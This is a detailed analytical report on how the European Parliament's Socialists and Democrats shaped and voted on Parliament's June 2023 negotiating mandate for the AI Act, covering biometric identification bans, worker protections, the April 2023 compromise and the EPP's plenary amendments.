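# The Socialists and Democrats and the European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating mandate on the AI Act

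## How does Parliament form a negotiating mandate, and what did the Socialists and Democrats want from this one?

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The text, which was not yet law, gave Parliament's negotiators a mandate for talks with the member states. One of the two lead negotiators, the Italian Brando Benifei, belonged to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Parliament's second-largest group.

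The EU makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each decide what changes they want, and the law passes only if both approve the same text. Parliament's mandate is the version it takes into talks with the Council. The Council had settled its own version of the AI Act in December 2022, six months before Parliament adopted its mandate.

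### From the Commission's proposal to a mandate

The Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by risk, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a running summary of the file. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. Systems on a "high-risk" list would be allowed if they met strict requirements and passed a conformity assessment. Some other systems would have transparency duties, and the rest would face no new obligations.

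The proposal also banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. That means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces, while the cameras are running. But the Commission attached three exceptions:

- a targeted search for particular victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or of a terrorist attack;
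- the search for suspects in any of 32 types of offence, provided that national law set a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, and each member state could choose whether to allow such uses. Identification from recordings was classed as high-risk rather than banned. In a press release from the same day, *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), the Greens/EFA group objected that automatic facial recognition would remain legal in public spaces.

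In Parliament, a proposal goes first to a committee, where a member called the rapporteur writes a draft report, in effect a first set of amendments. Other members then table their own. The rapporteur negotiates with "shadow rapporteurs", who represent the other political groups, to try to replace the competing versions with compromise amendments. The committee votes on the result, followed by the full Parliament, known as the plenary. The negotiators enter trilogues only after both votes. In these meetings, Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out the final law.

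The draft report on the AI Act came in April 2022, and the other members' amendments followed in June. In early July, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) warned that the tight timetable would make agreement harder. Members spent most of a year seeking compromises before the committee vote on 11 May 2023.

No group could pass a text alone. Parliament had 705 seats, so a majority took 353 votes if everyone was present and voting. In mid-2023 the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) held roughly 177 seats, S&D 143, the liberal Renew group 101 and the Greens/EFA 72. The conservative ECR and the far-right ID had a little over 60 each, The Left had just under 40, and the remaining members sat outside any group. The EPP and S&D together were about 30 votes short of a majority. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left together had almost exactly enough votes to pass a text without the EPP, but even a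 few defections would have left them without a majority. The negotiators also wanted more than a bare majority. *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*, an Agence Europe report from just before the May 2023 committee vote, emphasises getting a strong majority in plenary.

### Two committees and two rapporteurs

The AI Act dealt with products on the EU's internal market as well as policing and privacy, so Parliament gave it to two committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Under Rule 58 of Parliament's rules of procedure, they deliberated jointly and produced a single report, with one co-rapporteur from each. Benifei, a Socialist, was co-rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group, was co-rapporteur for LIBE.

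Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, was one of the shadow rapporteurs on the joint report, according to *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records. Parltrack's *1 Shadow reports of Jaak MADISON related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the Estonian Jaak Madison in the same role for ID. Five other committees supplied opinions: industry, legal affairs and culture, which were formally associated with the file, plus environment and transport. The EPP had no co-rapporteur, but its members Eva Maydell and Axel Voss wrote the industry and legal affairs opinions, respectively. Marcel Kolaja of the Greens/EFA wrote the culture opinion.

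A co-rapporteur's group expects him to deliver its priorities, but he also has to write a text that other groups will vote for. The draft report that the European Parliament (2022) published on 20 April contains, by the co-rapporteurs' own account, the points on which they "could easily agree". It adds a ban on predictive policing to the Commission's list of prohibited practices but leaves the three biometric exceptions unchanged. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, pointed out in *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* that Benifei had by then taken a strong public position for a ban in public spaces. The draft therefore shows where S&D's negotiator and Renew's agreed, but it is a poor guide to what S&D wanted, because Benifei may have postponed the demands that are missing from it.

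Tudorache kept both roles too. Less than eight weeks after the draft came out, he signed amendments of his own. Parltrack lists 361 under his name and 363 under Hahn's. Both lists begin with the same amendments, so he was evidently signing his group's proposals while steering the proposals of all the groups.

### What the group asked for before the deal

The two committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, Agence Europe reported. René Repasi, a German S&D member, signed several hundred of them, and these are the most detailed record of what Socialists wanted at that point. Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)* covers his proposals to both the joint committee and legal affairs. His signature does not prove that the whole group supported a text. The list includes two different definitions of an "affected person", which suggests that he signed more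 than one package of amendments. The case for calling an amendment an S&D demand is much stronger when it matches the group's public statements.

The S&D Group hardened its position on biometric identification between 2020 and 2022. In its November 2020 list of priorities, *Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, it described the misuse of biometric recognition as a possible threat to democracy, but asked only that the technology's use be necessary, proportionate and lawful. In October 2021 Parliament adopted a non-binding report on AI in criminal law by Petar Vitanov, an S&D member. The group's press release, *S&Ds on artificial intelligence*, presents the report as a call for a ban on police facial recognition, though Vitanov's own word in the release was "moratorium". By May 2022, when Parliament adopted the report of its special committee on AI, Benifei was promising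 in the group's *Artificial intelligence must benefit humans, not just be a tool* to keep fighting so that biometric recognition in public spaces would not be allowed in Europe.

Repasi's amendments put that promise into legislative text. They deleted all three of the Commission's exceptions and the accompanying authorisation procedure, and extended the ban to privately accessible spaces and the internet. The central amendment, number 1237, covered only live identification, while Benifei's public statement did not distinguish between live cameras and recordings.

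Renew began close to this position. Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands*, a trade-press article summarising an analysis by the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that in June 2022 the liberals sided with Social Democrats and Greens in wanting a permanent ban without exceptions, even for finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack. This second-hand account is probably oversimplified, since Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears* counted some Renew members among the doubters in May 2023.

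The evidence about the EPP is weaker still. In 2021 Vitanov, a political rival, accused it of trying to water down his report and create loopholes. Computer Weekly independently reported that members had voted down amendments that critics said would open the door to mass surveillance. This supports Vitanov's account of the dispute, but not necessarily of the EPP's motives.

The two co-rapporteurs disagreed least over the S&D's demand for a ban on **predictive policing**. The 2020 priorities had asked only for "special attention" to AI in law enforcement, not a ban. Vitanov explicitly opposed the practice in 2021, and the April 2022 draft prohibited systems that assess a person's risk of offending from a profile, personality traits or past crimes. Tudorache, Renew's negotiator, had signed that draft, so he and the S&D's negotiator both started out in favour of a ban. Repasi wanted to go somewhat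 further and cover "place-based" assessments, which rate neighbourhoods as well as people. His list also included bans on emotion recognition, on biometric systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, and on several uses of AI in asylum and border control. The 2020 priorities had asked for care in migration management but had not proposed any of these bans. The EPP's opening position on predictive policing is not clear from the 2021 quarrel, which was about Vitanov's report as a whole.

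**Protecting workers** was the most distinctively Socialist part of the programme, and the part the group had held longest. In 2020 the S&D Group asked that any AI law cover working conditions and give trade unions and employers a voice. It also suggested an "AI tax" to fund social protection for people who lose their jobs to the technology. The 2022 amendments dropped the tax and focused on the workplace. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives, inform the affected employees and get their consent before using an AI system at work. Member states could adopt stricter rules than the Act's and restrict or prohibit AI at work by law or collective agreement.

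The explanatory statement of the April 2022 draft, where the co-rapporteurs listed what they had agreed on, doesn't mention workers, so S&D was probably pushing on this issue without Renew. Biometric Update's survey of the groups' positions lists no position on workers for Renew or the EPP.

**Fundamental rights.** Repasi proposed that anyone using a system from the high-risk list should first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The user would have to work out who was likely to be affected, what harm the system might do to marginalised people in particular, and how to reduce it. Equality bodies, data protection agencies and others would get six weeks to respond. A user who could not mitigate the risks would not be allowed to use the system. The 2020 priorities had called for a common framework of risk assessment but not for this duty on users. The April 2022 draft mentioned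 such an assessment in the information that public authorities would enter in an EU database, but Repasi's proposal also covered private companies. He also proposed a right to an explanation of decisions based on AI and a right not to be subject to prohibited systems. EDRi had criticised the draft for lacking both.

Many of the conservative parties wanted a shorter high-risk list, according to Biometric Update, and thought companies could judge for themselves whether their systems belonged on it. Repasi, by contrast, wanted outside bodies to be able to check every use on the list. The Commission had reserved such checks mainly for biometric identification.

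S&D's position also differed from the co-rapporteurs' draft on supervision. S&D had wanted a European AI agency since 2020, and in the legal affairs committee Repasi tabled the amendments to create one. The draft kept the Commission's weaker alternative, a board of national authorities, but gave it more tasks. Maydell of the EPP also kept the board, and Parltrack's *Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)* records her proposal to attach an advisory council to it, with members from industry, research and civil society.

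The definition of AI determines how much software the law covers, but the 2020 priorities had proposed no wording for it. The Commission's text covered software that was built with techniques listed in an annex and worked towards "human-defined" objectives. The April 2022 draft kept the list but deleted "human-defined". Repasi dropped the list and covered any software that can "perceive, learn, reason or model" and so produce predictions, decisions or other output. Nicola Beer of Renew also dropped the list, but she preferred the term "machine-based system" and kept the human-defined objectives, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Biometric Update reported that the conservatives focused instead on narrowing the high-risk category.

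The June 2023 text contains well-known rules for foundation models, the broadly trained systems, such as GPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Neither the 2020 priorities nor the April 2022 draft contains such rules. Open Future noted that the draft had no amendments on general-purpose AI, although it classed AI-written articles that pass for human work as high-risk. The closest thing to an early S&D demand in these documents is an amendment Repasi tabled in the legal affairs committee, which would have required developers of general-purpose systems to give the companies using them the information they needed to comply with the Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the committees had debated the amendments.

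## What did the groups trade to reach the April 2023 deal?

Parliament's political groups reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 27 April 2023. In the clearest exchange, the EPP accepted limits on identifying people from recorded footage, and in return the other groups dropped a proposed ban on using AI for general monitoring of private communications. On most other issues, each side's aims and the outcome are clear, but it is unclear whether the groups traded one concession for another.

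About a dozen members negotiated the deal, and they signed an open letter of 17 April, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). S&D had two of the twelve signatories, Benifei and the shadow rapporteur Petar Vitanov. The EPP and the Greens had three each, and Renew and ECR had two each. In late 2022 Benifei had told a conference that S&D and Renew together were "almost a majority" (Bracy, *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*), though they were more than 100 seats short.

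The co-rapporteurs called the shadow rapporteurs to a five-hour meeting in Strasbourg on 15 February, Table.Media reported. It ended without an overall agreement. Nine days later, the co-rapporteurs circulated new versions of almost all their compromise amendments, according to Euractiv's Luca Bertuzzi. By 22 March the negotiators had discussed 14 sets of compromises and agreed on several issues, including the definition of AI, Agence Europe (2023) reported.

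### Defining AI

The co-rapporteurs started in 2022 from the "broadest possible definition" of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the EPP's Axel Voss, told Bracy that a narrow definition was their red line, because a broad one would make the Act overlap with more existing law. Tudorache, Renew's negotiator, also wanted to avoid regulating virtually all software, so S&D could not count on his support for a broad definition.

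By early March the groups had settled on a definition of AI close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Several groups and industry bodies had asked for this, according to Mangin in *'AI Act', MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. The result was closer to what conservatives wanted, while politicians left of centre had pushed for a broader definition, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. That is a trade-press judgement and does not name S&D, but it is consistent with Repasi's much broader definition.

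The left did keep one change from the April 2022 draft, the removal of "human-defined". The OECD's definition includes that phrase, but the agreed wording uses "explicit or implicit objectives" instead. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that a system falls outside the law because nobody set its goal.

### A narrower test and a longer list

The Commission had automatically treated every system on its list, Annex III, as high-risk. In late January 2023 the negotiators discussed requiring that a listed system also present a risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, as Mangin reported in *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems*. Almost any system on the list presents some such risk, so this condition would have excluded very few. The final compromise required a "significant" risk. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal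 on Artificial Intelligence Act*, that meant weighing how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm would be, and whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group.

Employment was among the high-risk uses in the Commission's text, so a company selling software to screen job applications, for example, would have had to meet the full requirements on risk management, data governance and transparency, whatever the software did with the applications.

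Under the compromise, whether hiring software is exempt depends on what it does. If it rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them, a mistake can keep someone from getting a job, and the same flaw may exclude thousands of people, or most applicants over 50. The company could hardly deny that the risk is significant. But if the software only flags applications with missing pages, and a recruiter still reads every one, the company has a plausible case for an exemption.

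Under the text that Parliament adopted in June, available on EUR-Lex, the company has to notify the national supervisory authority of its classification and give its reasons. The authority then has three months to object. The company may start selling the product before then, but it faces a fine if it has misclassified it.

It is unclear from press accounts of the deal which group asked for this test, but it resembles the self-assessment that many conservatives had wanted. The notification partly meets Repasi's demand for outside checks, though reading a company's reasons is a much weaker check than inspecting its system. The duties S&D wanted to place on employers and other users applied only to high-risk systems, so every exemption under the test would remove those protections too. Benifei conceded in *Tightening the guardrails for AI*, an article he wrote after the June vote, that applying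 the test would be "delicate".

The groups also made the list longer. Euractiv reported that "centre-left lawmakers" got very large online platforms' recommender systems added to it. These systems choose which posts or videos a user sees, and the rule would apply to social media platforms with more than 45 million users. This is the clearest gain that the press attributed to S&D's side of the chamber, although Euractiv did not name the group. Benifei also lists the addition among the things "we" achieved, but "we" apparently means Parliament or its negotiators, so the credit to S&D rests on the press report. He writes "as Socialists and Democrats" only when he turns to biometrics.

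The Greens asked for critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and water systems, to count as high-risk where it posed a severe environmental risk, according to Euractiv. The Commission had already listed safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Greens therefore gained only a new ground for calling such systems high-risk, which was harm to the environment, even if nobody's health, safety or rights were in danger.

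### Impact assessments, workers and supervision

In late 2022 Tudorache told Bracy that members on the left were calling for fundamental rights impact assessments, while members on the right wanted risk assessments to include a system's benefits. The co-rapporteurs required the impact assessments in a draft dated 16 January 2023, which Inside Privacy's *A preview into the European Parliament's position on the EU's AI Act* (2023) quotes. In their revision of 24 February they kept the requirement but slightly cut the assessments' minimum content and exempted systems that manage critical infrastructure. Mangin reported that the groups agreed on 29 March to require users of high-risk systems to carry out an assessment.

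Two groups claimed credit for this result. Benifei called the assessment "very important for our political group" and argued that only the user of a system knows the setting it will be used in and the people it will affect. In *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), the Greens/EFA group credited itself with the Act's safeguards on fundamental rights. Tudorache, who belonged to neither group, described the demand as coming from the left in general, which suggests that both groups shared it.

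The best evidence on workers' rights is the 16 January draft, which required employers to take the three steps Repasi had proposed (consultation, information and consent) before using a high-risk system. S&D's demand had therefore entered the negotiating text before the February meetings. Benifei's summary of the final text mentions an agreement with trade unions and a duty to inform workers, but not individual consent. The negotiators probably dropped consent, though it is unclear who objected or whether S&D got anything in return. Neither Euractiv nor Agence Europe mentions these duties in its account of the April deal, so the case that S&D won them rests on Repasi's amendments and Benifei's own summary.

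S&D gave up on a European AI agency early. Benifei told the same 2022 conference that he doubted Parliament would support a "full-fledged agency", although he expected a stronger body than the board the Commission had proposed. The co-rapporteurs then reduced the planned AI Office's tasks in the February drafts. Bertuzzi thought they might have been responding to worries about a lack of resources.

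### ChatGPT delays the vote

Rules for foundation models came late. In February 2023 Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. However, one provision in a high-risk list that the co-rapporteurs circulated on 6 February would have covered ChatGPT. It applied to AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human work, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament considers amendments to AI Act*, with an exception for text that a person reviews and someone takes legal responsibility for. Later that month the co-rapporteurs removed a different provision, which would have made developers verify that they had obtained their training data legally.

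On 14 March they proposed rules for general-purpose systems themselves. Developers would have to submit to external audits of a system's performance, predictability and safety, and document any risks they could not reduce, according to Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*. In the open letter of 17 April, the twelve negotiators promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act. Other members would have preferred a separate law, according to Mangin, in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*.

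Benifei, the Socialist co-rapporteur, and Tudorache proposed on the same day that companies should disclose the copyrighted material they use to train generative models. Four people who attended the meetings told Coulter and Mukherjee that the idea had support across the parties. Voss, a Christian Democrat, wanted a tougher rule requiring companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but the negotiators rejected it as too restrictive.

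The negotiators had planned to finalise the whole agreement on 19 April. Euractiv reported that they instead spent the meeting on the technical details of general-purpose AI and had to postpone the committee vote from 26 April to 11 May.

The final compromise put stricter duties on foundation models than on other general-purpose AI. In the last days the negotiators added a requirement that developers design generative models to comply with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. They also added fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, Agence Europe reported. They did not classify the models as high-risk, although some people inside and outside Parliament had asked for that or for an outright ban. Renew's Svenja Hahn called the outcome "innovation-friendly".

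Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" by how easily the members had converged. The groups seem to have needed more time because of ChatGPT, but not to have made concessions over it. The press credited the new rules to the two co-rapporteurs jointly rather than to S&D.

### Private messages and recorded faces

The groups had more trouble with the list of banned practices. In mid-April the negotiators considered banning AI tools for the general monitoring of "interpersonal communications", such as private messages. Euractiv does not say who proposed the ban. The EPP, which has a strong law-and-order wing, opposed it, and the others dropped it.

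In exchange, the EPP had to accept an extension of the ban on biometric identification. The compromise had until then prohibited only real-time use. Now it would also restrict "ex-post" identification, in which police run recorded footage through the software. They could do this only for serious crimes and with prior judicial approval. Mangin reports the same two conditions but not the exchange, so Euractiv is the only source for the exchange.

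This looks like a good bargain for S&D. The monitoring ban had been under discussion for only about two weeks, whereas the group had campaigned against biometric surveillance since 2021. The limits on recordings also went further than both the Commission's proposal and Repasi's central amendment. But they fell short of the complete ban Benifei had promised to fight for, because police could still use the software in serious cases. In his article, Benifei claimed the result for his group and called it "a good compromise", but did not mention the monitoring ban. Euractiv described what the EPP gave and got but did not name S&D as the other party.

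Other bans in the deal also matched S&D's demands, at least in part. The groups prohibited emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. They also extended the ban on predictive policing from criminal to administrative offences. They had in mind a Dutch scandal in which a flawed algorithm helped to wrongly accuse thousands of families of child benefit fraud. But they kept the word "purposeful" in the ban on manipulation because the majority did not want the ban to be too broad, although some members had warned that intent would be hard to prove.

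### The terms of the deal

An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that all groups would "have to support the compromise" and could not table alternative amendments. Table.Media separately reported that the shadow rapporteurs had agreed to support every compromise. Only technical adjustments were still possible before the committee vote.

Under a partial exception, the EPP could still try to change the ban on ex-post biometric identification, even though it had conceded that point in the exchange. In return, it agreed not to table "key" votes, meaning votes whose outcome might decide whether it supported the Act as a whole.

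Table.Media wrote the next day that no one was really happy with the result. Hahn told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2023), that conservatives and left-wingers had had to meet halfway. As a liberal, she had some interest in describing it that way. Benifei, by contrast, said the talks were hard above all because members pursued "very different positions" even "within the same political groups". If he is right, "the EPP accepted" describes what a few negotiators promised on behalf of colleagues who did not all agree with them. The promise not to table new amendments broke down before the June plenary, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act*.

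## How did the group vote, and did the deal hold?

All 23 S&D members who took part in the committee vote on 11 May 2023 supported the AI Act compromise. A week before the plenary vote on 14 June, despite the promise not to reopen the April deal, the EPP tabled amendments that would have let police use live facial recognition in three situations. S&D accused it of breaking its word. The plenary adopted the text with its ban on live biometric identification intact, so the substance of the deal held.

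### The committee vote

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists by name how members of the two committees voted on the text as a whole.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ID | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
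| **Total** | **83** | **7** | **12** |

S&D and the Greens were the only groups with no dissenters or abstentions. Repasi voted with the rest of S&D, though his 2022 amendments had asked for much more than the compromise contained. In April a Parliament official had said that all groups would have to support the text, but nobody from The Left did. No one from that group had signed the negotiators' April open letter, so it may never have considered itself bound.

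Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* puts the number in favour at 84, one more than the roll call lists. Neither source explains the discrepancy, which did not affect the result.

The committees also held a separate vote on the biometric ban, and the published figures for it conflict more seriously. Agence Europe reported 58 votes for the ban, 10 against and 36 abstentions. A press release from Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens/EFA, gives the result as 57:36:10 without labelling the numbers.

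Breyer's figures are probably right, and probably list the votes for, against and abstaining in that order. He used the same order a month later in *Historic vote* (2023) to report a proposal that failed by 277:306:38. Agence Europe therefore seems to have swapped the votes against and the abstentions. Thirty-six votes against would also make more sense than ten, because the EPP opposed the ban and had 29 members voting that day. Breyer's numbers add up to 103, the same as Agence Europe's total for the final vote, while Agence Europe's own biometric figures add up to 104.

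The roll call does not cover this separate vote, so it does not show whether every S&D member backed the ban. If all 23 did, the ban needed their support, because it would have lost by 34 votes to 36 had they abstained. It would still have passed if only Renew, with 17 members voting, or only the Greens, with 11, had abstained.

The EPP lost that vote but then supported the whole text. The 26 who voted in favour included Jeroen Lenaers of the Netherlands and Geoffroy Didier of France, who both later defended their group's amendments in June.

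### The EPP reopens the biometric ban

Members had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported in Euronews's *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that the EPP proposed allowing live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant.

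In the plenary debate on 13 June, Didier described the third exception differently, saying it would cover people who had committed offences punishable by at least three years in prison (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023, verbatim record). The two descriptions are compatible, because the EU's law on the European arrest warrant uses the same three-year threshold. In substance, the EPP was asking Parliament to return to the Commission's 2021 exceptions.

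Benifei treated this as a breach of the deal. "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face," he said after the vote, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso. Vitanov, who spoke for S&D in the debate, complained that the amendments would dilute the committees' agreement until the bans became meaningless. Members of other groups were harsher. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens asked the EPP's Andreas Schwab whether he thought it was all right to stab the rapporteurs in the back. Clare Daly said the EPP should be ashamed of "reneging" on the committee negotiations, although no one in her own group, The Left, had voted for the resulting text.

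In the week before the vote, The European Conservative reported that the EPP said the other groups had given it the flexibility to propose changes, and that those groups disputed this. Lenaers told the outlet that there was nothing wrong with adding new clauses. In the plenary, he and Didier argued only that the exceptions were justified, with Didier accusing the left of putting ideology before security.

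Schwab answered the charge of bad faith. He said that the EPP had requested separate votes on two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism, just as it had in committee. He added that everyone had known from the start that many members wanted them, including members well outside his group.

He was right that nobody could have been surprised by the EPP's opinion. The co-rapporteurs had known about the separate committee vote in advance and had told Agence Europe that it might be close. But his account of the June amendments left out the exception for criminal suspects, which would probably have applied far more often than the other two. The EPP had also drafted a new recital, an introductory paragraph that gives reasons for a law, so it was doing more than asking for another vote on existing wording. The freedom Euractiv had described in April concerned identification from recordings,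 whereas these amendments concerned live cameras.

The other groups could also argue that the EPP had already received a concession. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* reports that the amendments came as a surprise because the EPP had "obtained" the right for police to search recordings with a court's permission. The article dates this concession to after the EPP's defeat in committee, but it was already part of the April deal. In that deal, the EPP had accepted limits on such searches rather than gained a new right.

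Under the terms Euractiv reported, the EPP broke the agreement. But those terms are known only from press accounts, and the negotiators may have understood them differently.

Some S&D members also went beyond the deal by asking the plenary for a ban that the negotiators had left out. Breyer reported that, by the same deadline, members of the liberal, socialist, green and left-wing groups had requested a ban on automated behavioural surveillance, software that watches public spaces and alerts the police to "abnormal" behaviour. He did not name the socialists involved, and he attributed the request to members rather than to their groups, so it does not show that S&D as a whole had abandoned the agreement.

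### What the two sides argued on 13 June

Lenaers based his argument on missing children. He said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing, and that police therefore need every available tool. The figure is a reason to act quickly, but it is not evidence that live facial recognition would find a child in time, and he gave no example of a case in which it had.

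Vitanov replied with a story about a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers had evaded an AI system designed to detect people. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, others hid under cardboard boxes, and one disguised himself as a tree. Vitanov argued that criminals would likewise find ways to hide, and innocent people would suffer. The comparison was weak, because detecting a human figure is a different task from matching a face, and an abducted child is not trying to fool the camera. He was more convincing when he warned of racially biased results, which would be a problem in a democracy as well as under an autocratic government.

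Benifei gave Lenaers a better answer in his closing speech, pointing out that police could still search recordings after a crime, under a judge's control. Abduction is a crime, so police could use this power to look for a missing child. They would lose the chance to have cameras raise an alarm the moment the child, or the abductor, walks past. Several EPP speakers said that their exceptions would also require a court's approval, so the two positions did not differ on the need for a judge.

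The main disagreement was about scanning people the police were not looking for. Breyer argued that a live system has to scan every passer-by to look for even one person. He added that courts are always looking for large numbers of people, so police could have a legal reason to keep the cameras running most of the time. The EPP's exceptions limited whom the police could search for, but not whose faces the system would process. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP objected that opponents kept invoking China to shut down a debate about legitimate security concerns in countries governed by the rule of law. Several speakers had invoked China, so his complaint about the tone was fair, but it did not answer the point about passers-by.

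Agence Europe wrote that several S&D members spoke out against the EPP, but in the European Parliament's record, Vitanov is the only S&D speaker who criticised the EPP by name. Mihai Tudose, a Romanian S&D member, expressed some sympathy for the EPP's concern. He said in a written statement that the report did not always strike the best balance between human rights and the potential of AI, for example in fighting crime and terrorism. He did not say how he would vote.

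### The plenary vote

On 14 June Parliament upheld the ban on live identification by 335 votes to 235 and rejected the EPP's recital by 327 to 233, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported that all the EPP's other similar amendments also failed.

Schwab had been right that opposition to the ban extended beyond the EPP. The group had only about 177 seats, so at least about 58 of the 235 votes against the ban came from outside it. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian member of Renew, wrote that he opposed a complete ban on live facial recognition and would allow its use for very serious crimes with a court's permission. But Rob Rooken of the conservative ECR spoke against any exceptions, and Markus Buchheit of the far-right Alternative for Germany compared the EPP's idea to Chinese Communist surveillance, according to The European Conservative.

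Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei told Agence Europe that a very large majority of the EPP had supported it and that he expected the group to be constructive in the talks with the Council. If he was right about the vote, the EPP backed the Act after trying and failing to remove the biometric ban, as it had in May. At Tudorache's request, Parliament sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the Council, and the talks began that evening.

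S&D's vote in plenary is less clear than its vote in committee. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) for 14 June include a file of roll-call results, but the press reports give only overall totals, without showing how many S&D members supported the mandate or opposed the EPP's amendments, or naming any dissenters. The group's unanimous committee vote is weak evidence of how the whole group voted, since it covered only 23 of its 143 members.

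The same gap matters more for the amendments that went further than the deal, because several of them resembled S&D's own earlier demands. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 votes before the final one. The additional ban on behavioural surveillance failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions. The four groups whose members had requested it held about 350 seats, over 70 more than the votes it received. Eighty-four members of Parliament did not take part, but absences are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, so some members of those groups probably voted against the ban or abstained. The totals do not show whether any of them were Socialists.

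The Left's demands put S&D in a particularly awkward position, because S&D members might have to vote against their own former programme to keep to the April deal. Kateřina Konečná, the Left's first speaker, objected that the compromise would not automatically treat AI used for hiring, dismissals or access to education as high-risk, and that it would let employers monitor workers with AI without their consent. She said she could support the Act only if Parliament accepted her group's changes. Her colleague Cornelia Ernst called for a complete ban on facial recognition, including on recordings, and refused to support any law that would help to "perfect" human rights violations at the EU's external borders. Repasi had made similar demands in 2022, asking for workers' consent to be required and for several uses of AI in asylum and border control to be banned.

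Karen Melchior, a Danish member of Renew, felt less constrained and urged colleagues to vote for bans on behavioural recognition and on what she called "heartless automated migration decision-making". Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish member of the EPP, hoped that the migration proposals would fail, because she wanted AI to help control the borders. The proposals did fail. In its statement *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), the digital rights organisation Access Now wrote that Parliament had banned dangerous AI surveillance, "but not for migrant people at the borders". The European Conservative had reported that the committees banned AI for border security in May, but their ban covered narrower uses, such as emotion recognition in border management. Neither account gives the votes by group, so it remains unclear whether S&D's members gave up their earlier demands on migration to protect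 the deal or voted for them and lost.

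## Which of the group's priorities reached the adopted text?

The text that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 contains most of the gains S&D claimed that day, but the group described three of them too broadly. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives only about high-risk AI, and would not need their agreement before using it. The duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights also covered only high-risk systems. Only some parts of the text covered risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The final Act of 2024 weakened most of what the group had won.

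The claims come from the S&D Group's press release *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*. The adopted wording is in the amendments that the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal in January 2024 as C/2024/506.

### Surveillance and policing

The group's claim to have secured a ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces is accurate. The Commission had proposed banning live biometric identification in public places only when it was used for law enforcement. Amendment 220 removed that limit from Article 5(1)(d), so the ban would also bind shops, football clubs and local councils. Amendments 221 to 223 deleted the three exceptions for police. The ban covered privately owned places open to the public, and recital 9 gives sports grounds, schools and festivals as examples.

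The ban was narrower than Repasi had wanted in 2022. It did not cover the internet, homes, offices or factories. It also excluded one-to-one checks, such as an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

The group's press release did not mention recorded footage, although the adopted text strictly limited its use. Amendment 227 banned the use of identification software on recordings of public places, with one exception for police. They would need what the amendment calls "pre-judicial authorisation", apparently a judge's approval in advance, and the search would have to be strictly necessary to investigate a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

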